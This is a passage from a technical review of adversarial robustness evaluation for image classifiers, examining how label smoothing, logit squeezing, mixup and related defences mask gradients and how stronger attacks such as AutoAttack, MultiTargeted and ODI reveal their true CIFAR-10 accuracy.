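Label smoothing exposes a possible weakness in the DLR loss. A network that matched its smoothed targets perfectly would give all the wrong classes the same logit, for example 0.75 for the correct class and 0 for the other nine. The numerator would then be minus the denominator, so the loss would be −1 and its derivative with respect to the correct logit would be zero. The attack could start only by pushing the wrong logits apart. This may weaken the attack only slightly, because real networks never match their targets exactly and raising one wrong logit helps the attack anyway. Still, it is a reason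 to run the plain margin loss as well. On Croce and Hein's networks, the margin loss was never more than 5 points better than the DLR loss, but was up to 21 points worse.

Accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the developers had reported for 48 of the 49 networks without random components. It was more than 10 percentage points lower for 13 networks and more than 30 points lower for eight.

### Defences that changed the training objective

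AutoAttack is a fixed test that runs the same attacks with the same settings on every network. This makes results from different laboratories comparable and prevents developers from weakening the test by choosing the settings badly. In an adaptive test, the tester forms a hypothesis about why a particular defence stops the usual attacks, then designs an attack to get around that obstacle. Tramèr and colleagues described this process for each of the thirteen defences they tested. Three of these are closely related to label smoothing because they change what the network learns to output.

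The Max-Mahalanobis loss is a defence that gives each class a fixed centre $\mu_i$ in the network's feature space. Training pulls the features $g(x)$ of each image towards the centre of its class, and the network predicts the class with the nearest centre. The original evaluation treated the negative distances as logits and attacked the cross-entropy loss. Tramèr and colleagues found that the highest logit was usually near 0 and the others near −200. Logits that far apart saturate the softmax, so the gradient vanishes, as it did for distilled networks.

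Dividing the logits by a constant lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy only from 24% to 18%, so saturation was not the whole problem. The successful attack bypassed the softmax and minimised $\|g(x)-\mu_i\|_2^2$ for each wrong class $i$ in turn. This reduced accuracy to below 0.5% at a perturbation budget of 0.031.

Croce and Hein also tested this defence, listing its claimed accuracy under attack as 31.4%. They measured 89.48% accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy but 0.00% under the targeted DLR attack. A version with adversarial training fell from a claimed 55.0% to 43.48%, close to the 44.04% of an ordinary adversarially trained network. The ordinary network was much larger, so the comparison does not rule out some benefit from the new loss.

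**Ensemble diversity.** Here several networks vote, and training encourages them to disagree about the wrong classes. The training loss also rewards high entropy in the combined prediction. That pulls the probabilities towards equality, much as label smoothing does. The developers claimed 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.01. Tramèr and colleagues saw nothing in the defence that should stop an ordinary gradient attack, and suspected that the attacks had simply not converged. The original evaluation had used ten steps of $\varepsilon/10$. Their improvements, each added to the ones before, had the following effect:

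| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| As published | 48.4% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three runs per image | 7% |
| A boundary attack on the remaining images | 5% |
| The boundary attack, repeated | 0% |

The boundary attack starts from a heavily altered image that the network already misclassifies, then moves along the edge of the misclassified region towards the original image.

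In the original evaluation, PGD had, oddly, tended to do worse from a random start than from the unaltered image, probably because its steps were short. Ten steps of $\varepsilon/10$ let each pixel travel $\varepsilon$ in total, just enough to reach either edge of the allowed range from the centre. A random start on one side of the centre puts the far edge out of reach. AutoAttack also broke this defence without any adaptation. At a budget of 0.02, accuracy fell from a claimed 30.4% to 0.00%, and from 34.0% to 1.02% for a version with adversarial training.

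The error-correcting codes defence replaces the usual targets with strings of zeros and ones, one per class, and trains a separate network to predict each position. It picks the class whose string is closest to the networks' combined output. The developers claimed 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an attack budget of 0.031, and nearly 40% at 0.5. The second figure cannot be right, because a budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image into the same grey square, which limits any network to 10% accuracy on ten equally common classes.

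The code squashed each output into the range from 0 to 1, took a logarithm, applied a softmax and took another logarithm to compute the attack's loss. Tramèr and colleagues suspected this chain was numerically unstable. They removed the squashing and the first logarithm and switched the attack to a margin loss, which cut accuracy to below 20%. They then targeted each of the nine wrong classes from five starting points and counted success at any step instead of only the last, which brought accuracy below 5%.

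In each of these cases, a poorly chosen loss, too few steps or unstable arithmetic had made the defence look strong. AutoAttack corrects the first two automatically, which is encouraging for tests of label smoothing, since a smoothed network is an ordinary differentiable classifier with unusual weights. Tramèr and colleagues also warn that a loss can be inconsistent, meaning that even the input that maximises it may not be a successful attack. Cross-entropy has this flaw on heavily smoothed networks, where an attack can raise the loss by making the logits more equal without changing the prediction.

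### Mixup

Mixup is a way of training on blends of two images. The developer draws a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 and computes

$$\tilde x = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde y = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

where $y_i$ and $y_j$ are the one-hot targets. A blend of 70% cat and 30% lorry thus has a target of 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for lorry. If the partner image is random and all classes are equally common, the average target for a given $x_i$ is exactly a smoothed label with $\alpha = 1-\lambda$. Mixup differs from label smoothing in that the picture changes along with the target.

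Hongyi Zhang and colleagues introduced mixup in 2017 to improve generalisation and claimed that it made networks more robust to adversarial examples. As with light label smoothing, their networks resisted FGSM better than ordinary ones, but an iterative white-box attack still defeated them.

Mixup inference, a later defence, also blends images when the network is in use. It mixes the incoming image with 15 random images that the network assigns to other classes, using $\lambda = 0.6$, and averages the resulting logits. Blending shrinks the attacker's perturbation by the factor $\lambda$, as the defence's developers argued, but it also shrinks the original image's contribution by the same factor.

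Tramèr and colleagues examined the strongest version, which adds this step to a network that already had adversarial training on blended images. The network alone kept 42.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. The developers reported that the extra step raised this to 63.4% against an attacker who did not know about the blending and to about 57% against one who did. The small difference between the last two figures was suspicious, because knowing about a defence should help an attacker much more than that.

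The developers' adaptive attack had computed several complete perturbations without accounting for the blending and then averaged them, but averaging failed attacks rarely produces a good one. Tramèr and colleagues instead included the blending in the gradient computation, so that each step followed an average over many blends. Fifty steps of 1/255 reduced accuracy to 43.9%, and they expected more steps or repetitions to lower it further. This was only 1.4 points above the accuracy of the network without the defence, so nearly all the remaining robustness came from the underlying network's training.

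### Where AutoAttack overestimates robustness

Croce and Hein reported a clear failure of their own test, AutoAttack. The k-winners-take-all defence keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the others to zero, so a tiny change to the image can make the network's output jump. FAB found no adversarial examples, and misleading gradients weakened both APGD attacks. AutoAttack left 18.50% accuracy, mostly because of Square Attack, which left 20.44% on its own. When they doubled Square Attack's queries to 10,000 and gave it ten restarts, it left 8.0% on a sample of 500 images, less than half the standard figure. AutoAttack also overestimated accuracy on an adversarially trained network, but only by 0.03 percentage points. That network's developers had already run PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps.

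Networks trained with logit squeezing could be another such case. Square Attack with 20,000 queries had given the tightest bound on the robust accuracy of Mosbach and colleagues' logit-squeezed digit classifier, but AutoAttack runs it with only 5,000.

In a randomised network, a gradient computed for one random draw may be useless for the next, and an adversarial example that barely crosses the class boundary may fail on another draw. For randomised defences, Croce and Hein therefore averaged 20 gradients at each APGD step, used the untargeted losses and left out FAB. The results aren't directly comparable with standard AutoAttack figures because the attacks differ.

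In September 2026, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues published *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, which describes a network built from coupled oscillators with random starting states and trained without adversarial examples. They reported 76.63% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under the randomised version of AutoAttack. They compared it mainly with other randomised defences, the best of which had 71.29%, and said that figures for deterministic networks serve only as context. They also varied the number of PGD steps, ran Square Attack and transferred attacks from another network. These checks are sensible, but they all use general-purpose attacks, and an attack designed for the oscillators could still succeed much more often. One simple experiment would be to fix the random starting state and attack the resulting deterministic network. When Tramèr and colleagues did this with a randomised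 digit classifier, their attack's success rate rose from 90% to 100%.

### The leaderboard, automated attacks and shortened tests

RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, made AutoAttack the usual standard. Its founders restricted the leaderboard to networks that have usable gradients, always give the same output for the same image and do not run an optimisation procedure at test time, because AutoAttack is less reliable on other networks. Networks trained with label smoothing or logit squeezing meet all three conditions. By 2022 the leaderboard covered more than 120 models, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). It listed each model's AutoAttack result beside the best known estimate of its robustness, because a later attack can lower the figure.

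The same paper introduces AutoAE, which automatically searches for a good ensemble of AutoAttack's components. CAA, from 2021, also chains attacks automatically, but the user must set the length of the chain and the balance between success and speed. Both are designed to reach a high success rate in few steps. Such a search can find better settings and a better order for known attacks. It does not obviously answer Tramèr and colleagues' objection, because a combination of AutoAttack's components would include the blending step of mixup inference only if someone had first written it into the attack.

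Other researchers have shortened the standard test to save computation. In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026), Wang tested defences on 25% of the CIFAR test images, cut the attacks from 100 steps to 40 and left out the FAB attack. The accuracies were about half a percentage point higher than those on RobustBench. Wang argues that this does not affect comparisons, because every network faced the same shortened test.

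That argument holds only if the cuts weaken the attack equally on every network. They probably do for ordinary adversarially trained networks, where extra steps change little and the targeted DLR attack alone gives almost the same result as all four attacks together. This is less likely for networks that mask their gradients, where a different attack can be the strongest. On one such CIFAR-10 network tested by Croce and Hein, FAB gave the lowest accuracy of any single attack (35.41%), and the full ensemble lowered it to 34.22%. Using only a quarter of the CIFAR-10 test set (2,500 images) also leaves a margin of error of nearly two points around an accuracy of 70%.

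Wang's own defence is difficult to test. It classifies an image partly by its distance from class averages, which it recomputes from the network's predictions for the whole batch, so the averages jump whenever a prediction changes. Wang recognised that these jumps would make standard attacks fail, so he attacked two substitute networks without them, then used Square Attack on the real one. In this adaptive test, the defence still raised accuracy for the top-ranked CIFAR-10 network from 74.1% to 76.4%, but the 2.3-point gain is small enough that the omitted steps might account for some of it.

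### A test for a smoothed network

For a network trained with label smoothing or a logit penalty on CIFAR-10, the evidence so far supports the following procedure.

1. **Train two comparison networks.** Both should have the same architecture as the smoothed one. One has ordinary one-hot targets and the other has full adversarial training. If the smoothed network also had noise or adversarial examples in its training, a third network should have those without the smoothing. Attack all of them at the same budget, normally 8/255, and on all 10,000 test images.

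2. **Run the complete AutoAttack.** Report the accuracy left by each of the four attacks as well as the combined figure. A large gap between them, like the one between 89.48% and 0.00% for the Max-Mahalanobis loss, shows that at least one attack is failing.

3. **Attack the survivors with the plain margin loss.** Aim at each of the nine wrong classes, with fixed step sizes from $\varepsilon/10$ to $2\varepsilon$ and up to 1,000 steps. Count a success at any step, and keep adding random starts until accuracy stops falling. Shafahi and colleagues did not try this combination on their squeezed network.

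4. **Repeat the cross-entropy attack with larger logits.** Distilled networks required the attacker to divide the logits, but smoothed networks call for the opposite. At $\alpha = 0.95$, the logits are so close together that the cross-entropy gradient pushes up all nine wrong classes almost equally. If the attacker multiplies the logits by ten, a wrong class whose logit is 0.1 above another's gets 2.7 times its weight in the gradient, up from 1.1 times. The attack then concentrates on the closest rival. Several factors are worth trying, because too large a factor would saturate the softmax.

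5. **Use attacks that do not need the network's gradients.** Run Square Attack with at least 20,000 queries and several restarts, and transfer adversarial examples from the comparison networks. If either one breaks many images that survived the earlier steps, return to step 3 with different settings.

6. **Increase the budget.** Accuracy should fall steadily and be no higher than 10% at a budget of 0.5. If it levels off earlier, the attack is failing and the result at 8/255 is unreliable.

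7. **Combine all the results.** Count an image as robust only if every attack failed on it, and do the same for the comparison networks. The benefit of smoothing is the difference between the smoothed network and the one that differs from it only in the smoothing. Repeat the training with several random seeds before interpreting a difference of a point or two.

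## Label smoothing alone under improved attacks, 2020

Most of the networks that Shafahi and colleagues trained with label smoothing were also trained on noisy images. Fu and colleagues tested label smoothing alone on a WideResNet-34-10, a large network of a type common in robustness research. They trained versions on CIFAR-10 with different amounts of smoothing, $\alpha$, and attacked each one with 20-step PGD. Accuracy under attack became substantial once $\alpha$ passed 0.3, peaked at 0.9 and then fell. They used $\alpha = 0.9$ for all their later CIFAR-10 tests, so they chose the network on which PGD succeeded least often, which may not be the most robust one.

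For comparison, they used two adversarially trained networks of the same architecture. One had standard adversarial training. The other had TRADES, a variant whose loss penalises the difference between a network's predictions for an image and for its attacked version. The smoothed network classified 94.74% of ordinary images correctly, against 86.83% for standard adversarial training and 84.92% for TRADES. An ordinary network reached 95.44% but had 0% accuracy under PGD. With a budget of 8/255, the results were:

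| Attack | Runs per image | Label smoothing | Standard adversarial training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 67.17% | 56.88% | 64.87% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 1 | 64.01% | 52.32% | 56.12% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 1 | 74.83% | 51.24% | 55.09% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 1 | 73.15% | 51.14% | 55.89% |
| PGD, 20 steps, margin loss | 1 | 74.10% | 50.73% | 53.69% |
| MultiTargeted, 20 steps | 18 | 25.02% | 50.34% | 52.55% |
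| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy, 100 steps | 1 | 6.86% | 49.35% | 53.15% |
| Output Diversified Initialization, 20 steps | 20 | 0.15% | 49.13% | 52.71% |

The smoothed network beat both adversarially trained networks under the first five attacks but did far worse than both under the last three. The strongest attack left it with about 15 correct answers in 10,000. Under the same three attacks, the adversarially trained networks' accuracy was less than four points below its level under 10-step PGD.

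Fu and colleagues label the Auto-PGD column "AA", for AutoAttack, but ran only one of its four attacks, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy. Accuracy under the full ensemble could not have been higher than 6.86%.

### What the rising score shows

PGD's steps shrank as their number grew from 10 to 20, so the smoothed network's rise in accuracy from 64.01% to 74.83% does not mean that it resists a more thorough attack better. Its accuracy was also more than seven points lower under single-step FGSM than under 20-step PGD, a classic sign of gradient masking. Neither adversarially trained network shows anything similar.

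Fu and colleagues varied the number of steps and the step size separately in their own attack, which replaces each pixel with an unrestricted variable. With the number of steps fixed at 500, larger steps lowered the smoothed network's accuracy. With the step size fixed, its accuracy kept falling from 50 steps to 500, while the adversarially trained networks levelled off sooner. More steps therefore help the attacker, but PGD's small steps are the more likely reason it failed. However, this attack moves in proportion to the gradient, while PGD uses only the gradient's sign. Some of the benefit of larger steps may therefore come from compensating for small gradients rather than from escaping local peaks of the loss.

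### MultiTargeted and Output Diversified Initialization

MultiTargeted changes the loss from run to run. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, proposed that each run should pick one wrong class $t$ and raise

$$z_t - z_y$$

until the runs have covered every wrong class. The ordinary margin loss always pursues whichever wrong class is currently ahead, and that can be a mistake. In their example, the input is a single number and there are three classes. Moving right brings class 1 closer to the correct class, but never close enough within the budget, while moving left eventually puts class 2 ahead. An attack on the margin loss that starts on the right climbs towards class 1 and fails at the edge of the budget. Random starts put it on the right half the time, so two runs succeed with a probability of 75%. MultiTargeted needs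 one run for each wrong class and always succeeds.

Gowal and colleagues proved that this holds for any linear classifier if the allowed changes form a convex set, as they do under the usual budgets. A deep network is not linear, and each run can still stop at a local peak. Fu and colleagues gave each of the nine wrong classes two runs of 20 steps, with a fixed step size of $\varepsilon/10$, and 25.02% of the images survived. Gowal and colleagues had already reported that standard sign-based PGD on cross-entropy with fixed steps of about that size was suboptimal on every network they tried, and their own CIFAR-10 test of MultiTargeted used 1,000 steps and 180 runs. A tuned version of the attack would therefore probably leave far fewer images.

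Output Diversified Initialization (ODI) changes the starting point. Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, argued that random starts differ in their pixels but give the network nearly the same logits, so the runs that follow are too alike. ODI draws a random weight between −1 and 1 for every class, giving a list $w$, and takes two steps that increase the weighted sum of the logits:

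$$x_{k+1} = \Pi_{S(x)}\Big(x_k + \eta \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, w^\top z(x_k)\big)\Big)$$

These steps ignore the correct label and may raise the correct logit. The ordinary attack then starts where they end, and each run draws new random weights. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, Tashiro and colleagues measured an average distance of 6.41 between the logits at different ODI starting points, compared with 0.38 for random starts. Taking the same number of ordinary PGD steps from random starts gave 0.43, so the variety comes from the random weights.

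ODI's effect depends heavily on the network. It lowered accuracy on that adversarially trained network from 46.06% to 44.45% with 20 runs of 20 steps. On the smoothed network, one run from a random start left accuracy at 74.10%, while 20 runs with ODI and the same loss and step size left it at 0.15%.

Fu and colleagues concluded that changing the starting point helps most, larger steps come second and changing the loss helps least. Their experiments don't quite establish this order, because they did not include 20 runs of ordinary PGD per image. If every run had the same independent chance of success on every image, 20 runs on the margin loss would leave $0.741^{20}$, or about 0.25%, without ODI. But real images differ in difficulty, and runs on the same image tend to fail together. MultiTargeted's 18 runs all began at random points and still left 25%, so ODI's starting points probably did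 matter. Auto-PGD reached 6.86% in one run with the same loss on which PGD had failed, which suggests that its large early steps mattered too.

### A black image and borrowed examples

Many papers report a "CW attack" that is only PGD with the margin loss, as in the fifth row of the table. Fu and colleagues also ran Carlini and Wagner's original algorithm, which searches for a small change and has no projection step. They measured distance in the $\ell_2$ norm, with a budget of 140/255, and tried two starting points:

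| Starting point | Label smoothing | Standard adversarial training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black image | 8.49% | 42.12% | 51.29% |
| Original image | 37.83% | 43.14% | 52.73% |

Starting the attack from a completely black image instead of the original lowered the smoothed network's accuracy by 29 points and the other networks' by less than two. From the black image, the search approaches the original from far outside the perturbation budget, so it avoids whatever stalled the attack near the original.

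The 37.83% may also be partly due to the attack's settings. Carlini and Wagner searched for a suitable weight $c$ on the margin loss for each image, whereas Fu and colleagues fixed it at 0.1. A smoothed network's small logits shrink the margin term, so with a fixed $c$ the attack puts more emphasis on staying close to the original image and less on changing the class. Searching over $c$ might have broken the network from either starting point.

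The transfer test does not depend on the smoothed network's gradients at all. Fu and colleagues computed adversarial examples on an ordinary network and showed them to the three others:

| Attack on the ordinary network | Label smoothing | Standard adversarial training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 50.31% | 84.75% | 86.11% |
| PGD | 8.15% | 85.15% | 88.63% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 9.23% | 85.19% | 87.90% |

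An attacker who had never seen the smoothed network would have cut its accuracy to 8.15%, while 20-step PGD with full access left it at 74.83%. This is strong evidence of gradient masking. It also shows that most of the input changes that fool an ordinarily trained network still fool the smoothed one.

The last column is odd because the TRADES network was more accurate on the transferred examples than on unaltered images, where it scored 84.92%. Fu and colleagues may have used a different set of images for this test, such as those the networks originally classified correctly. That would make small differences between the columns unreliable, but it could hardly explain a gap of more than 75 points.

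Fu and colleagues still recommended smoothing for developers who want a low level of protection quickly, arguing that it adds almost no computation and withstands most common attacks. The transfer test makes that advice hard to accept, because anyone can train an ordinary network on similar photographs, run PGD (a common attack) on it, and use the resulting images against the smoothed network.

### The logit gap that smoothing prefers

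Why did PGD do so badly on this network? Part of the answer lies in the logits. The smoothed loss depends only on the gaps $M_i = z_y - z_i$ between the correct logit and each wrong one. It is a convex function of the gaps and treats all wrong classes alike, so its minimum has every gap equal to some number $m$. With $K$ classes, the loss is then

$$L(m) = \frac{\alpha(K-1)}{K}\,m + \log\big(1+(K-1)e^{-m}\big)$$

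Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{\alpha}{K} = \frac{e^{-m}}{1+(K-1)e^{-m}} = \frac{1}{e^{m}+K-1}$$

and therefore

$$m = \ln\Big(\frac{K}{\alpha} - K + 1\Big)$$

In Fu and colleagues' trained networks, which had ten classes, the distance from the lowest logit to the highest follows this formula closely:

| $\alpha$ | Preferred gap | Observed distance from lowest to highest logit |
|---|---|---|
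| 0.1 | 4.51 | 5.05 |
| 0.3 | 3.19 | 3.40 |
| 0.5 | 2.40 | 2.50 |
| 0.7 | 1.66 | 1.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.78 |

Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, had already pointed out that smoothing pulls these gaps towards a constant that depends on $\alpha$, while one-hot targets let the wrong logits differ widely. Guo, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing*, derived the best solution for an idealised network whose last-layer features can take any values. Their solution approaches the same gap as the penalty on the size of weights and features goes to zero. They also proved that the smoothed loss reaches its minimum only when all the wrong classes have equal probability.

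This equality could make the network harder to attack. At the preferred gap, a cross-entropy attack gives all nine wrong classes equal weight, and their directions partly cancel where they conflict. The margin loss uses only the wrong class with the highest logit, but when the nine logits are nearly equal, that class may change from one step to the next. MultiTargeted targets one class for a whole run, which would help explain why it did so much better than the ordinary margin loss. This cannot be the full explanation, because Auto-PGD broke the network with plain cross-entropy.

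### Why smaller logits are not enough

Shrinking the logits could explain the small gaps, but not the 74.10% accuracy that remained under PGD on the margin loss. Multiplying every logit by the same positive number $c$ moves no class boundary. The gradient of $c(z_i - z_y)$ is $c$ times the old gradient and has the same signs, so PGD would take the same steps and find the same adversarial examples. If smoothing had only shrunk the logits of an ordinary network, this attack would have left about 0% accuracy, so smoothing must have changed the shape of the logits as functions of the image.

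Fu and colleagues tried to explain the change with a drawing. The input is again a single number, and two curves show the correct logit and one wrong logit, with and without smoothing. Smoothing leaves the peaks and troughs in similar places but reduces the range of the curves. In the drawing, the points where the curves cross are then farther apart, so fewer of them lie within the budget. An attacker who lowers the correct logit step by step may reach the edge of the budget on the side without a crossing, even though there is an adversarial example on the other side.

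Shrinking the range of the logits does not by itself move the points where they cross. Suppose the correct logit is $4 - 2|x|$ and the wrong one is 1. They cross at $x = 1.5$ and $x = -1.5$. Dividing both by four gives $1 - |x|/2$ and $1/4$, which cross at the same two points. To move the crossings out to 2 and −2, smoothing would have to lower the wrong logit further, from $1/4$ to 0. The drawing relies on a change like this, with no reason given.

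If the crossings did move outwards for most images, smoothing would bring some real robustness. It can have brought little at a budget of 8/255, where nearly every image had an adversarial example. Smoothing could still have increased the distance to the nearest one, but by too little to matter at this budget. Measuring that distance, or repeating the ODI attack at smaller budgets, would show whether it did, but Fu and colleagues report neither.

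The other half of Fu and colleagues' explanation, that the downhill direction often leads to the wrong side, fits the data much better. It explains why attacks succeed when they start elsewhere, take large steps or use examples from another network. Fu and colleagues acknowledged that they did not know why smoothing changes a network in this way.

### Why earlier tests had found 0%

The accuracy of 74.83% under PGD seems to contradict Shafahi and colleagues, whose smoothed digit classifiers had 0% accuracy when trained without noise. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020) provide a closer comparison in *Imbalanced Gradients*, because they also trained a smoothed WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10. Their main attack, margin decomposition, first treats the two terms of the margin loss separately.

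| Test | Dataset and budget | Smoothing | Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shafahi and colleagues | MNIST, 0.3 | 0.2, 0.75 and 0.95 | PGD, 40 steps, either loss | 0.00% |
| Ma and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.5 | FGSM | 48.09% |
| Ma and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.5 | PGD | 10.86% |
| Ma and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.5 | Margin decomposition | 0.00% |
| Fu and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.9 | PGD, 20 steps | 74.83% |
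| Fu and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.9 | ODI, 20 runs of 20 steps | 0.15% |

Accuracy on MNIST was 0% both below and above $\alpha = 0.9$, so the amount of smoothing does not explain the result. The MNIST budget is almost ten times the CIFAR-10 budget, but changing a network's prediction on MNIST also takes much larger changes to the image. Carlini and Wagner's targeted attacks on undefended networks needed mean changes of 0.16 on MNIST and 0.013 on CIFAR-10, so both budgets are roughly twice what those attacks required.

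Results on MNIST can also be misleading. Fu and colleagues' own smoothed digit classifier kept 99.03% accuracy under FGSM, 0.08 points less than on ordinary images, while the same network trained with one-hot targets had 0%. Goibert and Dohmatob had also reported accuracy above 80% for lightly smoothed digit classifiers under an iterative attack. That attack starts from the original image. Shafahi and colleagues instead started from a random point, which may have been enough to escape an unhelpful gradient.

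Shafahi and colleagues' transfer results on MNIST agree with Fu and colleagues' on CIFAR-10. Adversarial examples from an ordinary digit classifier reduced the accuracy of Shafahi and colleagues' three smoothed classifiers without noise to between 16% and 30%. Their white-box attack reduced it further, as expected when the gradients are usable. On Fu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, however, transferred PGD examples were more effective than white-box PGD. Smoothed networks were therefore vulnerable in both studies, but white-box 20-step PGD revealed this only on MNIST. This may be because the larger CIFAR-10 network has a more complicated loss surface. Tashiro and colleagues suggested a similar explanation for why ODI helped more on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet than on MNIST.

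On CIFAR-10, the two networks differ in their smoothing and faced different versions of PGD. In their main experiments, Ma and colleagues ran PGD five times per image, with 100 steps of $\varepsilon/10$ in each run. Their adversarially trained network has the same accuracy in those experiments as in the smoothing comparison, so the smoothed network presumably faced the same attack. Fu and colleagues used steps of the same size but took only 20. The longer attack probably accounts for much of the difference between 10.86% and 74.83%, and the lighter smoothing for some of the rest. Nobody ran both attacks on both networks, so how much each contributed is unknown.

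These figures are consistent with one another as upper bounds, and the lowest for each network is close to zero. Fu and colleagues also reported 34.23% accuracy under PGD for a smoothed network on CIFAR-100, against 0.03% without smoothing. They reported no result for that network under any of the stronger attacks, so the 34.23% is no more reliable than the 74.83% was.

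## Heavy smoothing combined with weak adversarial training, 2019 to 2022

Fu and colleagues tested smoothed networks trained only on ordinary photographs. Four defences from the same years kept the heavily softened targets but added adversarial examples to the training, usually computed with a single gradient step to save time. They scored between 60% and 73% against ordinary PGD on CIFAR-10, compared with about 45% for standard adversarial training. Under later, stronger attacks, three of the four scored below standard adversarial training, though still above zero.

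### Four cheap defences

Wang and Zhang first compared two adversarially trained networks. One was trained against seven attack steps of 2/255 and the other against two steps of 8/255, but their accuracy under a 100-step attack was similar, at 47.2% and 46.2%. Wang and Zhang inferred that robustness might depend more on small gradients than on the strength of the training attack. On test images, the squared length of the loss gradient averaged 3.8 for an adversarially trained network and 395 for an undefended one. Their method, Bilateral Adversarial Training, aims for small gradients by perturbing both the image and its label.

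The image gets some random noise and then one step towards the "most confusing" class, the wrong class that the network considers most likely. For the label, the target of the correct class falls to $1-\delta$, and each wrong class $k$ receives

$$q_k = \frac{\delta}{K-1}\cdot\frac{v_k - v_{\min} + \gamma}{\bar v - v_{\min} + \gamma}, \qquad v_k = -\log p_k$$

where $\bar v$ is the average of $v_k$ over the wrong classes, $v_{\min}$ is its value for the most confusing class, and $\gamma$ is a small constant such as 0.01. The most confusing class therefore gets almost nothing, and the least likely classes get the most. If the network considers all the wrong classes equally likely, the second fraction is 1 and the formula gives ordinary label smoothing. On CIFAR-10, Wang and Zhang made $\delta$ as large as possible while keeping the correct target at least nine times any other, which puts $\delta$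 between 0.1 and 0.5.

The softened labels accounted for most of the gain. With one-hot labels, the one-step network kept 43.4% accuracy under 20-step PGD. Plain smoothing at $\delta = 0.5$ raised this to 53.3%, and the adversarial labels raised it to 55.3%. Halving the budget of the training attack to 4/255 helped further. After longer training, accuracy under a 100-step attack at 8/255 was 63.7% for the network trained at 4/255 and 55.2% for the one trained at 8/255. It is strange that training on weaker attacks would make a network more resistant to strong ones, and this could have prompted a search for better attacks. Wang and Zhang did run a 1,000-step attack, which left accuracy at 61.4% with cross-entropy and 59.3% with the margin loss. They also found that transfer attacks were less effective than white-box ones, and concluded that their networks did not mask gradients.

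On ImageNet, training a ResNet-50 with a two-step version took about two days on eight GPUs. With perturbations of up to 16/255, the model's accuracy was 14.9% under a 10-step untargeted attack and 4.0% under a 100-step one.

The same two researchers then developed feature scattering. Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training*, wanted to avoid label leaking, in which a one-step attack computed from the correct label leaves a trace of that label in the image, and the network learns to read the trace. Feature scattering computes its perturbations without labels. It takes a whole batch of images $x_i$ and their perturbed versions $x'_j$, and measures how far apart the two sets are in the network's logits $z$:

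$$D = \min_{T}\sum_{i,j} T_{ij}\Big(1-\cos\big(z(x_i),\,z(x'_j)\big)\Big)$$

$D$ is an optimal transport distance. Its weights $T_{ij}$ match original images to perturbed ones so that the total distance between matches is as small as possible, subject to every image being fully matched. Starting from a random perturbation, the method takes one signed gradient step to increase $D$, then trains the network on the perturbed images with label smoothing of 0.5.

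Zhang and Wang reported 70.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD and 68.6% under 100 steps. Using the margin loss lowered the 100-step figure to 60.6%. They credited the scattering, because accuracy under 20-step PGD was only 29.9% when they replaced it with random noise and 56.0% when they replaced it with a label-based attack. But all three networks had the same smoothing, so the comparison couldn't show what the smoothing contributed. The 29.9% is also suspicious, because that network had trained on no adversarial examples. Its accuracy fell to 18.3% with 100 steps.

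Adversarial interpolation, the third defence, also trains on perturbed images with perturbed labels and uses label smoothing. Ma and colleagues measured its released network's accuracy under PGD at 73.05%, the highest of the 17 defences they tested.

*Adversarial Vertex Mixup* (Lee, Lee and Yoon, 2020) introduced the fourth defence, which was meant to close the large gap between training and test accuracy under attack that remains after adversarial training. In the paper's toy problem, one feature indicates the class strongly and many others indicate it weakly. In a small training sample, some of the weak features look strong by chance. Adversarial training then relies on those and gives the remaining weak features no weight, although some weight on them would work better on new data. The paper proposed soft labels to keep those weights above zero.

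Their method finds an adversarial perturbation $\delta_x$ and extends it by a factor $\gamma \ge 1$ to a point they call the adversarial vertex. It then trains on a random point between the image and the vertex, with $a$ drawn evenly between 0 and 1:

$$\hat x = a\,x + (1-a)(x+\gamma\delta_x), \qquad \hat y = a\,\phi(y,\lambda_1) + (1-a)\,\phi(y,\lambda_2)$$

Here $\phi(y,\lambda)$ is a smoothed label that gives the correct class $\lambda$ and shares the rest equally among the others. As in mixup, the target changes along with the image. For example, if $\gamma = 2$, $\lambda_1 = 0.9$ and $\lambda_2 = 0.5$, the point halfway to the vertex is the usual adversarial example, but with a target of 0.7 for the correct class instead of 1.

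Lee and colleagues reported that their defence significantly improved robustness on four datasets. Muzammal Naseer and three colleagues retrained it for *Guidance Through Surrogate* and measured 70.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 100-step PGD, or 59.7% when the attack used the margin loss. They grouped it with feature scattering as a defence that combines smoothing with a single-step training attack.

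### The accuracy that remained

Ma and colleagues ran AutoAttack on the released networks for the first three defences:

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Ordinary images | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 90.25% | 73.05% | 36.46% |
| Feature scattering | 89.98% | 69.35% | 36.65% |
| Bilateral | 90.73% | 61.20% | 36.61% |
| Standard adversarial training | 87.25% | 45.32% | 44.45% |

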